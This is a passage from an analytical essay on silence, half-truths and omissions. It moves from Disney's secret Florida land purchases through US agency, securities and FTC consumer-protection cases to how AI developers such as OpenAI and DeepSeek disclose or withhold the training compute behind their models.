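Much of that evidence came from Walt Disney himself. In October 1965 Emily Bavar, who edited the paper's Sunday magazine, visited his studio with other journalists and asked whether he was buying the land. According to her column of 21 October, he neither confirmed nor denied it. He said he heard a lot of rumours, including one that he had bought the land himself. He added that he wasn't an officer of the company and couldn't confirm the purchase even if it were true.

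This refusal to answer made Bavar more suspicious, because a film-maker with no interest in Florida swampland would probably have said no. The joke about rumours was worse than a refusal, since it was true but invited her to think the idea was silly. Disney also knew Florida's tourist figures, and after listing reasons why the state's climate and population ruled out an amusement park, he explained how to get round them. Bavar had also learned from land records that money from Anaheim, the home of Disneyland, had bought property next to the site.

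Many years later, Bavar remembered the interview differently. She said Disney looked stunned, recovered and said "No", and she commented that he was not a good liar. If this memory is right, Disney lied to her. But her column is better evidence, because she wrote it within days and had every reason to report a flat denial if she had heard one. Foster's recollection of what Disney told him also supports the column.

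On Sunday 24 October the Sentinel ran the front-page headline "We Say: 'Mystery' Industry Is Disney". The governor confirmed it the next day with the company's permission. By then Foster had completed most of the purchases, so the company had little further need for secrecy.

### What an agent may hide

American law generally permits this kind of buying. Someone who acts through an agent is called the agent's principal. Rochvarg (1989), in *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals*, explains that a principal is undisclosed if the other party has no notice that the agent is acting for anyone else, and partially disclosed if the other party knows that there is a principal but not who it is. In either case, the principal can normally enforce a contract he authorised, and the other party can enforce it against him. In 1785 an English judge called the rule long settled, although critics have often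 found it odd that a person can be bound to someone he never knew he was dealing with. The agent is also liable on the contract, as Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) notes, which gives the seller some protection.

The rule has exceptions. Rochvarg lists contracts that the other party would have refused if he had known who the principal was. An old handbook, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Mistake As To The Person With Whom The Contract Is Made*, adds that an agent who passes himself off as the owner of goods may leave the real owner with no contract, because people have a right to choose whom they deal with. A false statement can also make a sale voidable, meaning that the deceived party can cancel it. In *Foster v. Cross*, as summarized by LexPlug, an agent lied about the buyers' finances and their experience as developers, and the court let the seller out of the agreement.

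So if a Florida rancher had asked Foster whom he was buying for, Foster could safely have said that he wasn't free to tell. Answering "Nobody, it's for me" would have been riskier, especially if the rancher had said he would never sell to a big company.

A lie about purpose doesn't always give the seller a remedy, however, as Felix Finley found in a South Carolina case. According to his complaint, Roy Dalton came to his office in February 1964 and offered to buy 138 acres. Finley asked why Dalton wanted the land and why he was in such a hurry. Dalton said he had just come into a large sum and wanted to invest it in timber for his children. He was secretly an agent for Duke Power, which was planning a huge hydroelectric project. Finley sold for $4,100, or about $30 an acre, and claimed the land was worth about $200 an acre to the power company.

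In *Finley v. Dalton* (1968), the Supreme Court of South Carolina assumed that all of this was true and still refused to cancel the sale. It accepted that a buyer who knows more than the seller must "limit himself to silence", but applied this rule only to material lies, meaning lies that bear on the decision to sell. Finley hadn't claimed that he got less than the market price. The court thought his complaint was only that he would have asked for more money, so it treated Dalton's story as no more than a failure to disclose.

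This seems to misjudge the lie's effect. If Dalton had answered, "I'd rather not say," Finley would have learned that a stranger in a hurry had a reason he wanted to hide. He could have waited, asked his neighbours whether anyone had approached them, or doubled his price. The timber story took those choices away by giving him a dull explanation for something that should have made him curious. The court may still have had good practical reasons for leaving the sale alone, since Finley waited more than a year before trying to cancel it and more than three before suing.

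### Holdouts, rewards and the sellers' complaint

The usual defence of secret land buying is that it avoids holdouts. Suppose a park needs 100 lots, each worth $1,000 to its owner, and would bring the developer $1 million more than it costs. Once he has bought 99 of them, the last owner can demand nearly the whole million, because he can't build the park without her lot. Every owner would like to be last, so they all wait, and the developer may give up on a project that could have made everyone better off. If nobody knows that he is assembling a site, each owner sells for what the lot is worth to her. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, likewise claims that efficiency can explain the rule on undisclosed principals.

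This defence fits only some of Disney's purchases. The first large tract, of 12,400 acres, belonged to three people, and at that stage the company could have gone elsewhere. Foster had recommended a site near Daytona Beach. Rival sites would have limited what the three owners could ask, even if they had known the buyer was Disney. Sellers could have asked for more once the company had committed itself. Much of the remaining land was a subdivision of five-acre lots that a man named Munger had sold by mail order in 1912 and 1913, and Walt Disney wanted 2,500 acres at the heart of it. Even there the company could manage without a few lots. The park opened although Foster never managed to buy one from a man in the Tennessee mountains.

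The defence also holds that people should profit from what they find out, since otherwise they won't bother to find it out. This argument gives Organ little support, because the whole city was about to learn of the peace and nobody gained much from his learning it an hour or two earlier. Disney has a stronger claim, because his secret was his own plan rather than a fact about the land that the owners had overlooked. The land was worth $180 an acre until he decided to build there, and most of the later increase came from his money and his plans. An owner who says he was cheated of the land's true value is partly claiming a share of the value that Disney added.

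The sellers could reply that the park also needed land, and that they owned it. When two people can both gain from a deal, they normally bargain over how to divide the gain, and an owner who doesn't know there is a gain to divide can't ask for a share. For a seller, wanting more money is not a trivial complaint. Disney could also have afforded to pay somewhat more. Doubling the price would have added about $5 million, when the company was making about $7 million a year and had already put $53 million into Disneyland. The Paris Review says that owners were more than happy to sell at $200 an acre, but they were judging that as the price of a swamp.

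The sellers' case shows that they lost something, but not that anyone deceived them. The agents who only declined to name the buyer left them uninformed in a setting where both sides keep secrets. An owner who would have insisted on $300 an acre from Disney was free to insist on it from Tomahawk Properties. Disney was still concealing his plans by Cicero's definition, since he hid them for profit from people who would have gained by knowing them. But Cicero's standard would require every buyer to behave like Scaevola, and few of the sellers probably met it in their own dealings.

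The excuse that silence is normal in a bargain depends on both sides knowing what kind of bargain they are in. By the summer of 1965, anyone who read an Orlando newspaper knew that a rich and secretive buyer was assembling a vast site, and could price their land accordingly. But Foster also bought from people in California, Texas, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania, many of whom had never seen their lots or been to Florida. They may have felt lucky to get an offer from an unfamiliar company for five acres of scrub. If the company had said it was acting for a large corporation it would not name, which is roughly what Foster told his own lawyers in Miami, these sellers would have known there was something to ask about.

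## Omissions and half-truths in American securities and consumer law

The owners who sold their land to Disney were negotiating a price and could expect the buyer to withhold information. People who buy a company's shares or tractors depend much more on what the company tells them. American law still starts from the Supreme Court's view in the New Orleans tobacco case that nobody has to volunteer information merely because the other side would like it. But courts and regulators have since had to decide when a company's silence is deceptive.

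The main test for shares is in Rule 10b-5(b), a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. It forbids making false statements of material fact and leaving out a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. An investor who sues must show, among other things, that the company had an intent to deceive or something close to it.

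### Merger talks and "no comment"

In 1976 Basic Incorporated began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering. Over the next two years it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board approved an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that early merger talks can be material, depending on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. Even a small chance of a takeover at twice the current price might be material. The Court also let the shareholders rely on a presumption that the market price reflects a company's public statements, so a shareholder who had never read Basic's denials of merger talks could still claim that the denials had cost her money.

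Basic had said something untrue, so the Court didn't need to decide whether silence would have been lawful. But the Court stated in a footnote that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless there is a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence.

In the same footnote, the Court acknowledged that "no comment" may amount to an admission if a company otherwise denies merger rumours when they are false. The man who denied the pool and the wine cellar but not the bomb shelter followed the same pattern. The Court said companies could adopt other policies and declined to recommend one.

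A dissenting judge in an earlier appeal, *Greenfield v. Heublein, Inc.*, had made a similar distinction. When the New York Stock Exchange asked Heublein about trading in its shares, he wrote, the company could have stayed silent or answered "no comment". By choosing to issue a statement, it took on a duty not to mislead, which is different from a duty to disclose.

Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, regrets the footnote in *Basic*. The Court took its rule about silence from *Chiarella*, a 1980 case on insider trading, where buyers and sellers are strangers who never speak to each other. Companies are rarely silent in that sense. They publish annual and quarterly reports, and after announcing their results they usually hold a conference call where analysts question managers. Langevoort thinks the law should treat these communications as a conversation, whereas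 many courts examine them one sentence at a time.

### The fuel oil that nobody mentioned

In 2024 the Court made the footnote's remark a holding. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a company that rented out storage tanks for liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

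Another SEC rule, Item 303, requires companies to describe in their regular reports any known trend that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. An investor, Moab Partners, sued Macquarie for fraud, claiming it had broken this rule by not mentioning the sulphur limit. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it, holding that failing to disclose what Item 303 requires could by itself support a fraud claim.

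In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that a pure omission cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if the company had a duty to disclose what it left out. A pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth is a statement that leaves out a critical qualification. The classic example is a seller of land who mentions two new roads planned nearby but not a third that might cut the property in half. In Sotomayor's other example, a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

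Her main argument was that the rule prohibits omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so someone has to identify a statement before asking what is missing from it. She also compared the rule with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the documents a company files when it offers shares to the public. That section expressly imposes liability for omitting a fact "required to be stated". Since neither Congress nor the SEC had used similar words for Rule 10b-5(b), she concluded that they had not intended the same liability. This inference from silence is fairly strong, because the drafters had Section 11(a) available as a model. Under her reading, the same omission can make a company liable to investors in one document but not in another.

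The federal government maintained that a breach of Item 303 could support a fraud claim if the investor proved everything else that fraud requires. The government and Moab had argued that investors know what Item 303 requires, so when a company reports some known trends and leaves one out, they assume there are no others. This is right about how people reason. The residents near the refinery likewise had good reason to feel safe when the manager didn't telephone. The Court didn't deny that investors might draw this inference, but answered that accepting the argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and make the special provision in Section 11(a) redundant.

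Langevoort agrees that an open refusal wouldn't deceive anyone. If a company announced that it would not provide the information required by Item 303, it would be breaking the law, but investors would know that something was missing. He thinks Macquarie's case was different. If a company's report describes two threats to its business and leaves out a third, he sees no real difference between its investors and the buyer who hears about two roads out of three. He treats the "statement made" as the whole list, so leaving something off makes the list misleading.

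This seems the better account of what misleads people. It also partly answers the Court's worry about Section 11(a), because that section would still apply to companies that openly refused to answer or left out the whole discussion. But the Court expressly left this possibility open. It had agreed to rule only on pure omissions, and it sent the case back without saying what counts as a statement, when a statement becomes a half-truth, or whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover silence. Langevoort expects companies' lawyers to argue that the omitted fact must concern the same subject as something the company said. Under that reading, a report that discussed interest rates but not fuel oil would be safe.

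### Adding a true sentence

Suppose a company in Ohio rents out refrigerated warehouses. Its largest customer, which fills two-fifths of the space, has privately said it will leave in March. No regular report is due for two months. The company issues a press release that says only, "We opened our sixth warehouse on Monday."

The release contains nothing about customers, so leaving out the departure is a pure omission. The company then adds a second sentence: "All ten of our largest customers renewed their contracts last year." This is also true, but a reader will naturally conclude that the customers are staying. The release is now a half-truth, and the company needs to disclose the departure to keep its own words from misleading.

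The company can correct this by adding that its largest customer has since given notice, or by deleting the second sentence. Deleting it would tell investors nothing about the departure, but the company would no longer be contributing to their mistake. Had the second sentence been "The new warehouse can store ice cream," it would have given nobody a reason to think the customers are loyal. A judge applying the Court's test would still have to decide whether "Our warehouses are 96% full" is misleading, since it describes the present accurately but may suggest that business is secure.

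An honest opinion can also be a half-truth. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case that Langevoort discusses, a company that supplied drugs to care homes told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The investors conceded that this belief was sincere, but claimed that the company's lawyers had concerns it had not mentioned. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, accepted that such an omission could make a sincere opinion misleading, because investors may assume that the company has a sound basis for it. The Court sent the case back to determine whether that had happened, and warned that it would be hard to prove.

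When nobody seems to be bargaining, people rely on one another to be helpful, as Grice described, and so they assume more than the literal words. If a stranger in a small town asks the way to a restaurant and a local gives accurate directions without mentioning that it is closed, the stranger isn't careless to set off. Langevoort argues that investors should be protected when they rely in the same way on a company's description of its own affairs, particularly if they have no practical way to check whether it is complete. Langevoort admits that when two people are haggling, the sensible response to a careful statement is often to suspect that there is more to it.

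He also cites psychological research in which people judged misleading someone with true statements to be less blameworthy than lying, and felt less guilty about doing it themselves. The half-truth rule does not treat misleading true statements more leniently than lies. A man who implied there was a pool by saying "My daughter learned to swim this summer" could not defend himself in a fraud case by pointing out that he never used the word "pool".

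### The tractors that sprayed burning fuel

For ordinary goods, much of the enforcement is done by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. Its use of "deceptive" is therefore closer to "misleading" as that word was used in the example of the man and his garden.

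Under this policy a seller can deceive customers without making a claim in words, because offering something for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. A dealer who sells a nearly new car at close to the list price may mislead buyers by not mentioning that it was a rental car. But the FTC needs some basis for saying what buyers assume. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that tourists thought Alaska Natives had made them.

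The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) set out the limits of this approach. Harvester had made about 1.3 million petrol-driven tractors since 1939, with the fuel tank just above and behind the engine. The fuel could get hot enough to boil, and if someone then opened the cap, fuel could shoot up to 20 feet into the air, drench the driver and catch fire. The record contained more than 90 incidents. Twelve people were seriously burned, and one of them died.

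Reports began reaching Harvester in 1955. In 1958 it described the problem in a bulletin to dealers, who generally didn't pass such bulletins on. In 1963 it put a warning in the manuals for new tractors not to remove the cap while the engine was hot or running, and in 1976 it added a similar label to the tank. Neither mentioned that the fuel might erupt. Harvester didn't explain the danger to customers until 1980, when it wrote to about 630,000 of them and offered them a safer cap.

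An administrative judge found that the long silence had been both deceptive and unfair. The Commission upheld only the finding of unfairness. It accepted that selling a tractor implies that the machine is reasonably safe, but not that the sale implies the machine is free of every hazard. The Commission concluded that twelve serious accidents among 1.3 million tractors, or about one in 108,000 over more than 40 years, didn't make the tractors unfit for ordinary use, so the sale had conveyed nothing false.

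That left a pure omission, which the Commission defined in almost the same words Sotomayor used 40 years later. The Commission gave two reasons for not calling such omissions deceptive.

- Consumers can be wrong about almost anything, from the salt in canned beans to the canner's policy on trade with Chile. If failing to correct any of these mistakes were deception, advertisements would disappear under disclaimers.
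- A seller who says nothing about a subject usually hasn't made a deliberate choice to mislead, so a regulator can't presume that forcing him to speak would do more good than harm.

The Commission therefore applied the unfairness test it had set out in 1980. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The burns were plainly substantial. The 1980 warning campaign had cost about $2.8 million, which the Commission thought modest compared with the injuries, and a clear sentence in the manual might have been enough.

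Harvester's manual told drivers to leave the fuel cap alone, without giving the reason. Harvester's best argument was that drivers could have avoided injury by following that instruction. But one farmer used to loosen his cap several times a day because the hissing bothered him, and nothing happened except a puff of air. Another said he had never imagined that the fuel could erupt. Drivers knew to keep flames away from an open tank and thought they could manage that. The Commission concluded that people can't reasonably avoid a danger if they know which precaution to take but not why it matters.

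In earlier decades the Commission had called similar silences deceptive, in cases about a toy that could break and injure a child's eye and clothes made from highly flammable rayon. In 1984 it explained that the law of unfairness had been so undeveloped in those decades that it usually had to describe a case as deception in order to bring it. The participants who called Bob's silence about the paint a lie did something similar when they had no better word to choose.

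The newer label, unfairness, describes the wrong better than deception does. Harvester doesn't seem to have wanted farmers to believe that opening the cap was safe. If a man silently watches a stranger walk towards a rotten footbridge, the stranger can complain that a word from the man would have prevented the fall, even if the stranger had no opinion about the bridge. Harvester had a stronger duty than that man because it had built the tractors and knew more about the danger than the people driving them. The distinction also affects what a regulator has to prove. The Commission held that deception never has benefits worth weighing, whereas silence often does, since warnings cost money and too many of them make the important ones easy to miss. A harmful silence is therefore wrong only if the benefits of speaking would have outweighed the drawbacks. Harvester's silence was wrong by that test,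 but the Commission issued no order because the company had by then warned its customers and stopped making petrol tractors.

### Whether the rule rewards saying nothing

In securities law, the distinction between a half-truth and an omission can decide whether investors get any money back. A company that says something reassuring about fuel oil risks a lawsuit on behalf of everyone who overpaid for its shares. Under *Macquarie*, it faces no such suit under Rule 10b-5(b) if it never mentions fuel oil, even if the SEC's rules required it to. Labaton's *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, written from the investors' side, warns that this may encourage companies to keep quiet about troubling subjects.

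Managers have many reasons to withhold bad news. In one of Langevoort's examples, a company's largest customers have sharply cut their orders because they are unhappy with its product's quality. The managers hope to fix the problem before anyone notices, and they may lose their jobs if they don't. They may also reasonably fear that an announcement would drive away the remaining customers. Even current shareholders might prefer silence, since disclosure would lower the value of their shares. But people who buy shares in the meantime pay too much.

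The Court replied that other rules cover such silence. Investors can still sue over half-truths, Section 11(a) still applies to the documents for a public offering, and the SEC can punish a company for breaking Item 303 whether or not it deceived anyone. Analysts can also ask about a subject that a company has avoided, and a manager who answers has made a statement. Labaton suggests that investors may have to rely on such questions.

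Langevoort finds the point about the SEC true but misleading. The heavier two of the SEC's three tiers of civil penalties generally require proof of fraud. To bar someone from serving as a company director, the SEC has to show that he is likely to break the law again, which depends largely on how deliberate the violation was. And analysts can ask about a problem only if they suspect it exists. Item 303 still makes the silence unlawful, as the Court says, but a company deciding whether to mention its fuel oil will also consider what happens if it is caught, and in that respect *Macquarie* made silence the safer choice.

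## What AI developers say and withhold about the size of training runs

Publicly traded American companies have to report on their business every quarter, though investors can't always sue over omissions. Companies that build the largest AI models face much less pressure to disclose the size of those models. Outsiders can see them buy chips and build data centres, but most of the leading developers now say little about how much of this computing power goes into any one model.

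A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers, mostly by having the model predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. The size of a run can mean the amount of text, the amount of computing or the cost. Engineers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By that rule, its training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

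Forecasters want such figures to judge how fast the field can move, because developers with similar methods have generally got better models by using more compute. Investors want them to estimate what the next model will cost, and environmental researchers want them to estimate how much electricity it will use. Lawmakers also use compute as a rough sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about three times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.

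### A refusal with reasons

In March 2023 OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and described it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI said in the report that it would give no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

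OpenAI's refusal is like the man in the garden saying "I'd rather not tell you", except that OpenAI also gave a reason. Everyone knew that OpenAI had the figures and was withholding them, so the refusal gave nobody a false belief about them.

OpenAI wanted to show that it had accurately predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some of which had used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It published a graph of this but set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the horizontal axis, so readers could see the proportions but had to guess the actual amounts. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to work out the model's size from the graph. One calculation gave about 17 trillion parameters, but a model that large would have needed about 60 times as much text as was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Assuming a design that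 uses only part of the model on each token lowered the estimate to about 1.1 trillion, so two reasonable guesses in the same paper differed by a factor of 15.

OpenAI's reasons are harder to check than its refusal. It cited competition and safety together without saying which reason applied to which details. If a company withheld everything because of its rivals and mentioned safety only because it sounded better, its explanation would be dishonest even though its refusal was honest. The report neither shows that OpenAI did this nor rules it out.

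### What developers publish now

Most of OpenAI's competitors have become similarly secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Training compute was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. Nine of the 13 named their computing provider, which reveals little.

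The average fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 of the 100 questions new and only nine unchanged. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations in training. In 2025 it gave no figure, although it still had one of the three highest scores. IBM scored 95, so answering nearly all the questions is commercially viable for at least one large company.

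Silence can be worse when a developer has promised to disclose. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Google published the documents for its Gemini 2.5 model very late. British lawmakers objected because Google had publicly committed to releasing them. Anyone who relied on that commitment had grounds for complaint that nobody had about GPT-4's compute, because OpenAI had openly said it would withhold that information.

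Developers disclose more about models that anyone can download. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists what several of these developers have said about training.

| Model | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2.788 million | $5.576 million |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | not listed | 2.1 million, on H100s | not listed |
| Apertus-70B | 4,096 H200s | about 6 million | not listed |
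| ERNIE 4.5 | 2,016 H800s | not listed | not listed |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s | about 258,000, for one stage | $0.53 million, for that stage |

The chips differ in speed, so the hours are not directly comparable. The figures also cover different things. MiniMax's half a million dollars paid for three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That figure excludes the cost of the earlier model MiniMax started from and of the 7.5 trillion tokens of further training it did before the reinforcement learning. A reader who compared only the last column would conclude that MiniMax-M1 cost a tenth as much as DeepSeek-V3, even though every number is probably correct.

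OpenAI has an obvious reason to give chip-hours for gpt-oss but not for its flagship models. Anyone can download gpt-oss and count its parameters, so disclosing its compute reveals little. Outsiders can't infer from the missing figures whether the flagships' chip-hours are surprisingly high or low.

### "We are not and won't for some time"

Developers get into more difficulty when they say something about a training run and let listeners infer the rest than when they refuse to give a figure. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 13 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the letter by video at an MIT event. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not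 and won't for some time," he said.

Altman said much the same twice more that spring. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), he told a Senate hearing in May that OpenAI had no plans in the next six months to train the model that would become GPT-5, and said in June that the company was "nowhere close to it".

Later reports fit what he said about GPT-5, but they also show that OpenAI had another model in development. In October 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI's engineers had begun work in late 2022 on a model called Arrakis. It was supposed to run ChatGPT more cheaply, but OpenAI dropped it by the middle of 2023 because it was less efficient than the company had hoped. In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", without naming the model. If this was the run that Altman had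 been asked about, it began about a year after he said that it would not start for "some time".

His answer would be a half-truth if it was true about GPT-5 but led people to think that OpenAI was building no new model at all. The charge has some merit, because the letter's signatories were worried about any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name, and OpenAI decides which model to call GPT-5. The statement to the Senate was somewhat better in this respect, because it covered the model that would become GPT-5, even if that model did not have the name yet.

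But the case against Altman is weak. He was correcting a specific claim about GPT-5, and the correction seems to have been accurate. Arrakis was meant to be cheaper to run, so it may not have been the kind of system the signatories wanted to pause. Altman also told the same audience that OpenAI was still working on its existing model. He said it was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter left out. The Decoder took this to mean plugins, which let the model search the web or run other software.

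So Altman gave a true answer to a narrow question, and it misled only people who took it as an answer to a broader one. He could have helpfully added that OpenAI was working on other models, but he had no obvious duty to tell a conference about an unfinished product. The senators had a better claim to know. They could have asked whether OpenAI was training, or planned to train, any model with more compute than GPT-4, which would have been harder to avoid than a question about a model's name.

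Altman's denial also corrected a mistake. In February 2023, according to The Decoder, Morgan Stanley had concluded from sales of Nvidia's graphics cards that OpenAI had already started training GPT-5. The bank was inferring a purpose from purchases that anyone could see, but a company can use the same cards to train a different model or to answer customers' questions, and OpenAI already had a great many customers. But the denial made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent later, because if it had switched to "no comment" once it started training, people who remembered the denials would have guessed why.

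### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Altman's listeners had to infer what he had left out. The Chinese company DeepSeek told its readers what it was leaving out, but many of them overlooked the disclosure.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and estimated its training cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns from text, took 2,664,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H800 chips. Teaching it to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and post-training, which adjusts the model's behaviour, took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that renting a chip costs $2 an hour, so it estimated the cost of all 2,788,000 hours at $5.576 million.

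Immediately after giving a cost figure, the "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" says that it covers only the model's "official training" and excludes earlier research and the experiments in which engineers change one part of a design or data set to see what difference it makes. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying its GPU hours by an assumed rental price, so it isn't a record of spending.

The figure for the official run is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a run of this kind should need 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the hours DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost was only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed cheaper computing. Because the check relies on DeepSeek's own account of the model and its data, it shows only that the numbers are consistent with one another.

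Others soon repeated the price without its caveats. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) said that the model had apparently been trained for about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. *LLMs4All* compared the price with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. Such a comparison is fair if both figures cover only the final run but not if the larger one includes research, and a reader who sees only the two prices can't tell which is the case.

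Experiments can account for most of a developer's computing costs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, found from press reports that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments, rather than on final training runs or serving customers. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how its spending was divided. If it had spent ten times as much on experiments as on the official run, the computing to develop the model would have cost about $61 million, and the published figure of $5.576 million for the official run would still be correct.

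The shortened figure therefore left many people with a false idea of what it takes to develop such a model. A small company that believed the figure might try to build a rival with $6 million and run out of money before settling on a design. An official might conclude that restricting chip sales is pointless because a good model needs so few chips.

DeepSeek included the necessary qualification where a reader would look for it, so its own statement was not a half-truth. Its wording did invite a generous reading. It wrote of its "total training costs" and said they came to "only" $5.576 million, so it clearly wanted to impress people. But advertising an achievement isn't deceptive if the claim is accurate and its limits are plain.

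Most of the responsibility lies with those who repeated the price. A writer who read the qualification in the next sentence and left it out to make a better story was telling a half-truth. One who copied the number from another article misled readers by accident, and could have avoided this by opening the report. But the number was DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek benefited from the misunderstanding. Like the woman whose landlady misread her packed trunk, it had some duty to correct a mistake it hadn't intended. That would have meant repeating its qualification whenever a customer or official quoted the price to it as the cost of developing the model.

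### The name GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company had to give the model some name, but by then a new whole number suggested a much larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole number in the series. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have required about 10²⁷ operations, a million times as many as GPT-2.

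OpenAI had also made an intermediate model, GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5* quotes one of its engineers as saying that OpenAI was aiming for "another 10x jump" with that model. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, although anyone who trusted the pattern would have expected it to use about ten times as much.

Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had found a better way to spend their money. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of training models to reason through problems then made post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training for GPT-4.5. With the new methods, it could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.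 OpenAI could perhaps have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors.

These are estimates, and Epoch AI stresses that the exact numbers are uncertain. It is also unclear what to count. If a large model writes practice material for a smaller one, the compute that trained the large model arguably belongs in the smaller one's total. Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because it estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone who took the name GPT-5 to mean a bigger project was therefore probably right, although the final training run was probably not bigger.

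A name isn't an assertion, so OpenAI can't have lied by choosing the name GPT-5. The better comparison is with the refinery manager who stopped telephoning the town. OpenAI had kept to a pattern long enough for people to rely on it, then broke it without publishing the figure that would have shown the change. But the manager's calls were meant to inform the town about danger. OpenAI's version numbers mostly indicated to customers that a new model was better than the last, and GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

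OpenAI had also given some warning. At the MIT event in 2023, Altman said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). In February 2025, he announced that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model built by the older method of ever larger pre-training (Fortune, 2025). The AI critic Gary Marcus drew the natural conclusion the same month, before GPT-5 came out: "pure scaling of data and compute didn't even get us to GPT-5" (Fortune, 2025).

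Insiders may have known sooner that the model numbers no longer tracked compute. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. OpenAI's internal name for it was Orion, and *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that its improvement over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's had been over GPT-3. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI gave the larger run the lower number because the result was disappointing, and kept the 5 for a model that performed well enough to deserve it. That is a reasonable way to name a product, but forecasters who assumed that a higher number meant more compute would have been wrong about which run was larger.

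The audience was therefore mainly responsible for its mistaken belief about GPT-5's compute, though the name encouraged it. Customers lost nothing from the mistake. Forecasters and investors had more at stake because they used each new model to judge whether larger runs were still worthwhile, and OpenAI could have corrected them with one sentence. It would have had a real duty to do so if it had used the old pattern to persuade anyone, for example by telling an investor that each generation takes a hundred times the compute and then presenting GPT-5 as the next generation.

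### The reasons for keeping quiet

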